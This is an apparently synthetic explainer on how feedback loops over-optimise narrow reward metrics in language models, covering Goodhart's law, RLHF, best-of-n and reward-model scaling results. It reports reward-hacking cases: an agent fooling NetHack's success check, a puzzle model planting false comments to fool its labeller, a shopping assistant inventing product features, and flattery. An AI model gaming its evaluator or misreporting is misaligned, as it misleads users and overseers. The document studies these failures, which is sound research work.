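# How feedback loops over-optimise narrow metrics in language models, and how wider measures are meant to correct it

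## How scores steer language models

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next piece of text is and picking one. Developers shape what it writes by scoring its outputs, then changing the system so that high-scoring kinds of output become more common. The scores can come from people comparing answers, a second model grading them, a program running tests on them, or users pressing a thumbs-up button. Such a score measures only part of what people want, so it can keep rising after the system has stopped improving, and sometimes while the system gets worse.

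In an early case, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT model to raise a score for positive sentiment and accidentally pushed the training too far. Whatever story a prompt began, the model led it to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model cut the story off with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) first put the case in writing, from Christiano's recollection. The team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into it further, so this is an anecdote without published data.

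Nobody established why the model favoured weddings. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such stories from machine-learning researchers, suspect that the people who labelled the training texts had consistently rated wedding stories as very positive. They also quote Christiano's own guess, that a weak predictor of sentiment was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. On both accounts, the score may have correctly rated weddings as cheerful, but it did not measure whether the ending fitted the story.

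### Policy, proxy metric and broader goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers also apply its terms to language models, calling the model a *policy*, which is a rule that gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a given input $x$. Training replaces a starting policy $\pi_0$ with a policy $\pi$ that gives outputs different probabilities for the same inputs.

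The *broader goal* is what the people affected want from the system, including whatever no single score records. The *proxy metric* is the score that developers actually optimise in its place. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes $R(x,y)$ for the worth of one output by the broader goal and $\hat{R}(x,y)$ for its proxy score. Averaging over the inputs that the system meets and the outputs that the policy gives yields one number for each:

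$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)].$$

Developers can estimate $\hat{J}$ as often as they like, but $J$ is an idealisation, so researchers use expert review or a separate set of tests in its place. Wahi asks them to state what these substitutes measure instead of treating them as oracles.

One more quantity describes how far optimisation has moved the policy. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the new probabilities with the old:

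$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on outputs that were rare under the old one. Suppose the starting policy chooses evenly among four answers and the new one always gives the same one of them. The divergence is then $\log 4$, or about 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the change improved it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting any score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

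### Training, selecting and prompting

The best-known way to steer a language model with a score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3. They argued that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at doing what its user intends. In RLHF, people first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers fine-tune the model to imitate those answers. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people mark which they prefer.

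From these comparisons the developers train a *reward model*, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties that number to the comparisons as follows:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with the same score, and that they will prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means choosing its weights so that these predictions match the recorded choices.

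After that the human raters can go home, at least for a while. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make well-scored answers more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective, which subtracts a charge for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, commonly the starting one:

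$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of straying. With $\beta$ at zero, only the reward model's score counts.

Scores can come from language models or programs instead of people. An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt to grade outputs, often with a written rubric. It costs far less than human raters, but as Wang and colleagues note, the model being trained then learns to match one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and preferred wording. For code and mathematics, developers often use programs as graders, such as unit tests or checkers that compare the final answer with the known one. These are harder to influence but measure less. For example, a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to a correct proof and to a lucky guess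 with invented reasoning.

*Best-of-n* leaves the weights alone. The system draws $n$ answers from the policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ presses harder on the score, and Gao and colleagues calculate the resulting movement as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting policy, calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, is about 1.8 nats for sixteen answers and about 10 for 60,000, the largest number tested. Wahi, following later work, treats this expression as an upper bound. Best-of-n can return only answers that the starting policy might have written anyway, so its exposure to a flaw in the score depends on how often that policy writes answers that exploit the flaw. If one answer in a thousand gets a much higher score than it deserves, a batch of sixteen will contain at least one such answer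 about 1.6% of the time, and a batch of a thousand about 63% of the time.

Developers can also steer a model by changing its prompt, which may contain instructions, worked examples or stored notes. A person or an automatic search edits the prompt, measures the score on a batch of tasks and keeps the edits that raise it. Wahi separates this from refinement inside a single conversation, where a model revises one answer after criticism. A misleading phrase in such a conversation may spoil one answer, whereas the same phrase in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. People can read a prompt, but reading it does not reveal its effects, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal and a long addition hardly at all.

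### One turn of the loop

A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which the score of one output shapes later outputs. In each turn, the system produces an output, a scorer or an audience reacts to it, and the reaction changes the system before it produces the next output. A turn in the wedding case would have run roughly as follows. The policy finished a story, the sentiment model scored the ending, and the update made the words of cheerful endings slightly more probable, so the next story ended slightly more cheerfully. Each turn may look normal on its own, but over many turns the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs.

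A best-of-n call becomes part of a feedback loop when developers train on the selected answers or paste them into later prompts. A single call is not a loop on its own, because nothing carries over to the next call, but it can still select answers that the scorer has mistakenly rated too highly.

A score's effect can carry over from one round to the next through text, as when a model rewrites its own draft or a developer rewrites the prompt while the weights stay fixed. It can also carry over through users, whose reactions to what they read feed into the next version. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, used thumbs-up data in this way. The effect can also carry over through the weights, since training on one score may change how the model behaves on tasks that score doesn't measure.

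### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general worry predates language models. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Neither wording gives a cause for the collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause it, which often occur together.

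*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing but noise. Let the proxy equal the goal plus a random error. Choosing the output with the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for a lucky error. When a system returns the best of sixteen answers by reward-model score, the winner is likely to be a good answer, and also one that the reward model overrated. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in the goal is a fixed fraction of the gain in the proxy:

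$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is on expectation one point better than average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score, the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. They can both be right, because discounting corrects the forecast of how good the winning answer is, but if every answer carries the same amount of noise, the ranking stays the same and the same answer wins. Gao and colleagues note that, with well-behaved noise, the expected gain in quality is always a positive fraction of the gain in score. Such noise can therefore make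 quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make quality fall. If quality does fall as the score rises, either the noise is not well-behaved or another mechanism is at work.

*Extremal* Goodhart is one possible explanation. Optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Longer answers were better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model scores length highly. The policy then produces answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. They had seen policies do this in other experiments. The wedding parties may plausibly be another example. Readers may well like a cheerful turn in an ordinary story, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to a model that makes every story a wedding.

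In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy does nothing for the goal. Suppose informative answers are good and also happen to be long. Padding an answer then raises its score without adding information, because length itself does not improve answers, even within the familiar range.

*Adversarial* Goodhart arises when another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for this. Dharna and colleagues describe something close to it in a system for inventing programming puzzles, in which one language model wrote the puzzles and a second labelled the skills each required. When they started the system with only three puzzles in its archive, the writing model began to preface simple scripts with comments claiming that they required tree traversal or string manipulation. The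 labelling model copied these claims, so the archive appeared to fill with varied problems. It is doubtful that the writing model had a goal in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, but it did not need one because, as Wahi remarks of optimisers in general, keeping whatever scores well can be enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's weaknesses.

### Recognising over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means raising a proxy metric past the point where the broader goal stops improving or gets worse. The working test looks at successive rounds, $t$ and $t+1$, and asks whether the proxy rose while an independent measure of the goal fell:

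$$\hat{J}(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat{J}(\pi_t) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t).$$

Gao and colleagues produced this pattern under controlled conditions, with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. The independent measure has to be held out from the optimisation; otherwise it is just a second proxy. A fall in one round may be chance, so a fall is evidence of over-optimisation only when it exceeds sampling error or persists.

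A wide gap between $\hat{J}$ and $J$ does not by itself make optimisation harmful. A proxy that adds the same bonus to every output's true score overstates quality everywhere but still ranks the outputs correctly, so best-of-n under that proxy does no harm.

The proxy often rises while quality stays flat. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the proxy does nothing for the true goal and strong when it harms that goal. They prove that the difference depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are. Wahi reports a production system in which quality stayed flat. An edit to a prompt raised the share of explanations that an LLM judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations had taken on the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision, the share of reported defects that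 were real, did not change. The test above would have missed this because neither measure fell. This is a single observation from one system, but it shows why it is worth reading the outputs themselves when a score rises sharply and an independent measure stays flat.

*Reward hacking* means earning a score through a strategy that does not do the intended task. Usage varies, and Wang and colleagues list over-optimisation as a near-synonym, but the distinction is useful because a hack can be present from the first round, without the rise and fall that marks over-optimisation. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that researchers rewarded for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed. But it had stayed on the first level and eaten a hallucinogenic mould, which made nearby monsters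 change appearance at random. When one looked like the Oracle, the game's checker recorded a success.

*Overfitting* is the more familiar failure, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. As Lambert explains, both results come from the same measure applied to different data. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, but the score measures the wrong thing. The two failures overlap. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy, and a reward model that has overfitted its own comparisons gives the policy more errors to exploit. Testing on new prompts usually shows which problem a developer has. If the reward model's score drops on them, the policy has overfitted. If the score holds up but independent raters like the answers less than before, the problem is the score,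 and more prompts of the same kind will not fix it.

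## What a narrow metric leaves out

People want several things from an answer at once, and a score has to put all of them into one number. Wang and colleagues call this *objective compression* and write it as

$$e(x,y) = C(z; x, y).$$

Here $z$ stands for everything that matters about the answer, including its truthfulness, tone and safety, and $C$ is the procedure that compresses all of it into the score $e$. Very different answers can get the same score. If a curt but correct answer and a charming but wrong one both get 7 out of 10, an optimiser that uses only the score treats them as equally good, and training tends to shift towards whichever is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues call traits such as length and deferential formatting *survivor features*, which are easy to detect and so still affect the score after compression.

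Every score discards information. Some scores do no harm, and the damage others do depends on what they discard. Wahi notes that one number can preserve the ranking of outputs that a task needs, even though it discards everything else.

### Four kinds of loss

A metric can omit a quality entirely. A test suite that checks a program's results but not its memory use can pass a wasteful program. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small workshop study of a legal-reasoning model, describes a reward that counted surface features of the text and had no penalty for failing to commit to an answer, so the best policy under it never commits. Training increased the surface features, but accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell. The share of outputs in the required answer format dropped by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. When the model did answer, it was right somewhat more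 often than before, though this is based on few answers. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", but the training logs show outputs running on until they reached the length limit, so the model may instead have run out of room.

A score can also measure a quality incorrectly, as when a judge mistakes a stock phrase for sound reasoning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives the full reward once for reaching its goal, but also receives a twentieth of that reward for every moment it spends at an intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little reward. Staying at the intermediate stage gives more reward on average over time, so the best policy under this reward never pursues the goal. A research assistant rewarded a little for each source it opened, as well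 as for the finished report, might keep opening sources for the same reason.

A score also leaves out effects that appear after it is given. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on satisfaction ratings that simulated customers gave before they found out whether the product met their needs. The ratings rose while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero, and the assistant began claiming that products had features they lacked, such as 8K resolution. Ordinary RLHF comparisons also miss later effects because, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) observes, raters judge a short text and not what happens when somebody acts on it.

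A model's response may also affect people who have no part in scoring it. Someone who asks for a glowing review of a restaurant they have never visited may rate the result highly, but the people who later choose the restaurant because of that review cannot rate it. Social media feeds have the same problem on a larger scale, because a click records one user's reaction but little of the effect on everyone else.

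### Why uncounted qualities fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why optimisation tends to lower a quality that the metric leaves out, rather than letting it drift up or down at random. In the paper's model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and the person's utility $U(s)$ increases with each of them. The designers give a machine a proxy that depends on only $J$ of these attributes, where $J < L$. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, limits what is possible, and $C$ also increases with each attribute, so having more of any attribute uses up a shared resource. Each attribute has a minimum value.

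Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system optimises. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The feed starts out in chronological or random order, which they assume is good for diversity and the community. Optimising the proxy raises utility for a while, then utility levels off and falls. They found the same pattern for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

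Under the constraint, utility is highest when each of the four attributes is 5. Utility is then 20, and the proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, is 10. The proxy is highest when those two attributes are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. This raises the proxy to 14.1 but lowers utility to 14.1.

To prove this, suppose the machine has settled into a final state in which some uncounted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource, which the machine could use to increase a counted attribute and raise the proxy. The original state therefore did not maximise the proxy. So if the process settles anywhere, every uncounted attribute must end at its floor. The machine doesn't need to represent the uncounted attributes or aim to lower them for this to happen.

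The same trade-off can occur between two attributes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model's accuracy $a$ and friendliness $f$ must satisfy $a + f = 10$, that the goal is $\sqrt{af}$, and that the proxy is $f$ alone.

| Friendliness $f$ (the proxy) | Accuracy $a$ | Goal $\sqrt{af}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who compared the first two rows would conclude that friendliness was a good proxy, and between those rows it is. Beyond $f = 5$, each unit of friendliness gained is worth less than the accuracy given up for it. At $f = 9$, a small amount of accuracy is worth nine times as much as the same amount of friendliness, but trading accuracy for friendliness still raises the proxy.

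### What the result depends on

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows uncounted attributes falling to their minimum values. They call this result unsurprising and say the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". But their second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

One condition is that, for every level $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The other condition is that at least one uncounted attribute has a minimum low enough that things become very bad before the attribute reaches it. In the illustration above, neither accuracy nor the goal can fall below zero, which limits the loss. Without compactness, some incomplete proxy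 can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Compactness is hard to check directly, so they give a more intuitive condition that guarantees it. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the utility gained by spending a little more of the shared resource on attribute $i$. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and the cost of adding more never becomes negligible. Diminishing returns can produce this pattern, and so can rising costs. A trade that was worth making at first then becomes a bad one, and a fixed proxy keeps rewarding it.

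The shared budget is the theorem's most doubtful assumption when applied to language models. Answers have limited length and readers have limited attention, so a paragraph of reassurance may well displace a paragraph of evidence. But a more capable model can be both friendlier and more accurate than its predecessor, and a model that has not yet reached its limit can improve on one without losing the other. The theorem also describes the result of optimising to the maximum, whereas developers usually stop well before that. It gives a reason to expect trouble from prolonged optimisation of an incomplete score, but it does not predict how soon the trouble will start.

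### Holding things fixed, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the machine leave the uncounted attributes unchanged. If it does, and the proxy scores the counted ones correctly, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. In the friendliness illustration this would be safe but useless, because the budget is already used up and friendliness can rise only if accuracy falls. A system with some budget left could still improve. But the designer would have to make the machine preserve many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

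They also consider letting a person watch what happens and, at regular intervals, either change the proxy or switch the machine off. This guarantees very little on its own, because a machine might gain a little of a counted attribute by destroying a great deal of an uncounted one. The only sure protection against such a machine is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. They therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers uncounted attributes only to free resources for counted ones. A person who always counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity is then guaranteed an improvement, as long as each change is small.

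At $f = 2$ in the illustration, friendliness has the higher sensitivity, so the person is right to optimise it. At $f = 5$ the two sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop. If the model had started at $f = 9$, the person should have optimised accuracy instead.

The two remedies also work together. In each round, the person includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the metric, while the machine holds the others fixed. Under the standard assumptions that utility is concave and the constraint is convex, this process reaches the best possible state.

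All the versions with a changing proxy rely on a person to update it. The machine has to change the world slowly enough for that person to react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change the proxy. The person also has to know which attributes currently matter most, including those that were too hard to measure. In the recommender example, somebody would have to notice that community well-being had become the most urgent concern, even though they had no measure of it.

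### Proxies that can never mislead

Instead of asking what happens under a particular constraint, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies could never lead an optimiser astray. They call a proxy *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$\hat{J}(\pi') > \hat{J}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

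If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward. The definition depends only on whether an optimiser could move from one policy to the other, not on how likely it is to do so.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Raising the proxy score gains at least one point from those rooms and loses at most one from the kitchen, so the owner's total cannot fall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

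Ignoring differences in importance also has mixed results. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives each of them one point is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that omissions are safe when all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes.

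Unhackable proxies are much rarer for a language model than for the robot, because the model spreads probability over many outputs, while the robot's choices are all or nothing. Suppose a question has three possible answers, worth 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 1 and 0 because the grader cannot tell good from excellent. The proxy never ranks a worse answer above a better one. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1. A policy that gives the best answer 80% of the time and the worst answer 20% of the time has an average true value of 1.6 but an average proxy score of 0.8, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

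Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open* subset, meaning that we can shift the probabilities of some policy slightly in any direction and still have a policy in the set. Over such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Unless the proxy and the true reward improve in the same direction, some small shift in the policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

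The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A language model with a maximum answer length can meet the first assumption, but its weights may not be able to produce every small shift in probabilities, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply.

For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always some unhackable proxy that distinguishes between policies without copying the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on a single line. A developer choosing among ten finished versions of a model would normally meet this condition. However, finding a suitable proxy requires knowing the true reward.

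### Omission without harm

Even over the largest sets of policies, an unhackable proxy can be a poor measurement. Wahi's constant bonus, which leaves every ranking correct, can even differ from one prompt to the next:

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) + c(x) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}[c(x)].$$

A judge who marks every answer to a hard question three points too low does no harm, as long as the policy doesn't influence which questions people ask.

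If every answer a model could give is equally polite, leaving politeness out of the score lowers every answer's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Omission becomes dangerous when the missing quality varies between outputs and an optimiser can raise the score by giving up some of that quality, as with accuracy in the friendliness illustration.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can go wrong even when the proxy ranks answers in the correct order. If the proxy scores a bad answer above the starting policy's average, training by small steps may first move towards that answer and stall there. A constant error avoids this problem too, because it leaves the gaps between scores unchanged.

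A hackable proxy does not necessarily get hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value counts against the proxy, even if no optimiser would find that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found that optimisation led to hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deploying it, instead of trusting the reward as a full specification.

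The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is closer to what a developer would want to know. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and it counts an optimised policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition. If the model in the illustration starts at $f = 2$, where the goal is 4, then moving to $f = 9$ counts as reward hacking because the goal falls below 4. Moving to $f = 7$ does not count, because the goal is then about 4.6, even though optimisation has gone past the best point.

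### Onions and the rest of the shop

These results come from simple mathematical models, in which someone can write down the true reward. An experiment with language model agents is closer to the situation of a developer who picks a sensible-looking score for part of a job. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated produce wholesaler. Each morning for 90 days, an agent reads the sales records, orders stock from suppliers and decides whether to buy emergency supplies for any of its six restaurant and catering customers whose orders it can't fill. After the last day, the grader calculates how much the value of the business has changed. This is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, wasted stock, compensation owed for incomplete deliveries, running costs and an allowance for future orders lost from customers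 the business has let down.

Before training on whole quarters, Bansal and colleagues trained the agent only on restocking onions. They rewarded each morning's decision separately, with an allowance for sales lost to empty shelves. The reward compared the estimated margin on that decision with the result of a fixed buying rule. Training reliably raised this reward on the business the agent trained on, but the value of the whole business over 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other stores. Bansal and colleagues do not report the size of the fall.

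Consultations with wholesalers and checks on the flow of goods pointed to three connections that the onion reward had left out:

- **Deliveries.** Suppliers charge a dispatch fee on orders below a minimum weight, so the cost of ordering onions depends on what else is on the truck.
- **Ageing stock.** Produce lasts for several days, so one morning's order affects how much the shop must discount or throw away on later mornings.
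- **Cash.** All purchases draw on the same working capital, and money spent on onions is not available for emergency supplies.

Cash is a practical example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's shared resource, and the stock ages after the score has been calculated. The onion reward favoured large orders of a single item. In early prototypes, these orders overfilled the storerooms, and as many as 306 cases in a quarter were turned away at the loading dock.

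Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of gap with other measures. They trained a model to imitate the tool calls from 44 highly profitable runs, and its prediction error on unseen examples fell from 0.499 to 0.273. When they put the model in charge of the shop from Day 60, 17 of 24 runs ended early because of errors such as malformed tool calls, and none beat the run it continued. They suspect that the records lacked the hidden reasoning that had kept the original runs coherent.

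Grading an agent's written diagnosis would also have been misleading. In 323 quarters where incomplete deliveries reduced customers' later orders, the agents recorded the connection in 69, but they also protected all six customers within three mornings in only 12 of those 69.

Scoring the business through to the last day includes the missing costs in the reward. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model this way, starting from mornings late in the quarter and rewarding it for making more profit than an earlier run from the same point. On a business it had not seen, the trained model withdrew protection from its customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8 before training. It still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, $1,489 less than the untrained model with the same instructions. The standard error was $1,133, so the difference in profit could be due to chance.

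The test simulates one kind of business, using rules for customer loss that the researchers wrote themselves. The wider score sets aside money for customer orders lost in the 28 days after the quarter closes, but it leaves out later losses and any harm to people outside the business.

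## How optimisation magnifies a metric's errors

The onion experiment compared an agent before and after training, so it showed that a narrow reward did damage but not when the damage began. Finding that point requires measuring quality at many stages of optimisation, and paying people to judge the answers at every stage is expensive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a second reward model in place of human judges. Later studies still build on their measurements.

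### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang's team had trained on real human comparisons. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a network's size.) The experiment treated this "gold" model's score as the truth. A policy based on GPT-3 wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores as optimisation proceeded.

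One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred answers, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

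### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score $R$ against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)}$, after shifting the scores so that the starting policy gets zero. For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, respectively, they found

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

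Fitting the curves to the data gives the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. This $\beta$ is different from the one in the RLHF objective, which sets the penalty for straying from the original model.

To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope of the curve to zero:

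$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gold score is back at its starting level when $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the same step gives

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

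In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, quality under best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to $d = 4$, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. A developer whose reward model had the lower $\beta$ would run out of computing power long before quality began to fall. In reinforcement learning, the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so raising this ratio from 2 to 3 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 55.

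The researchers found both formulas by trying several shapes and keeping the ones that fitted best, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinitely steep slope at the starting point, so it probably fails for very small amounts of training.

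### What moves the peak

Larger reward models do better. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and $\beta$ falls as size increases. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size and let only $\beta$ fall. A larger reward model therefore barely changes the early part of the curve but makes the peak later and higher.

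More comparisons help too, as long as they are new. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat guessing. Guessing gives a test loss (a measure of error) of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that a larger policy does not exploit a given reward model faster, though two sizes of GPT-3 are weak evidence of a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still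 cites this result on the question and notes the same limitation.

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. In effect, the penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

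### Lucky errors and unfamiliar answers

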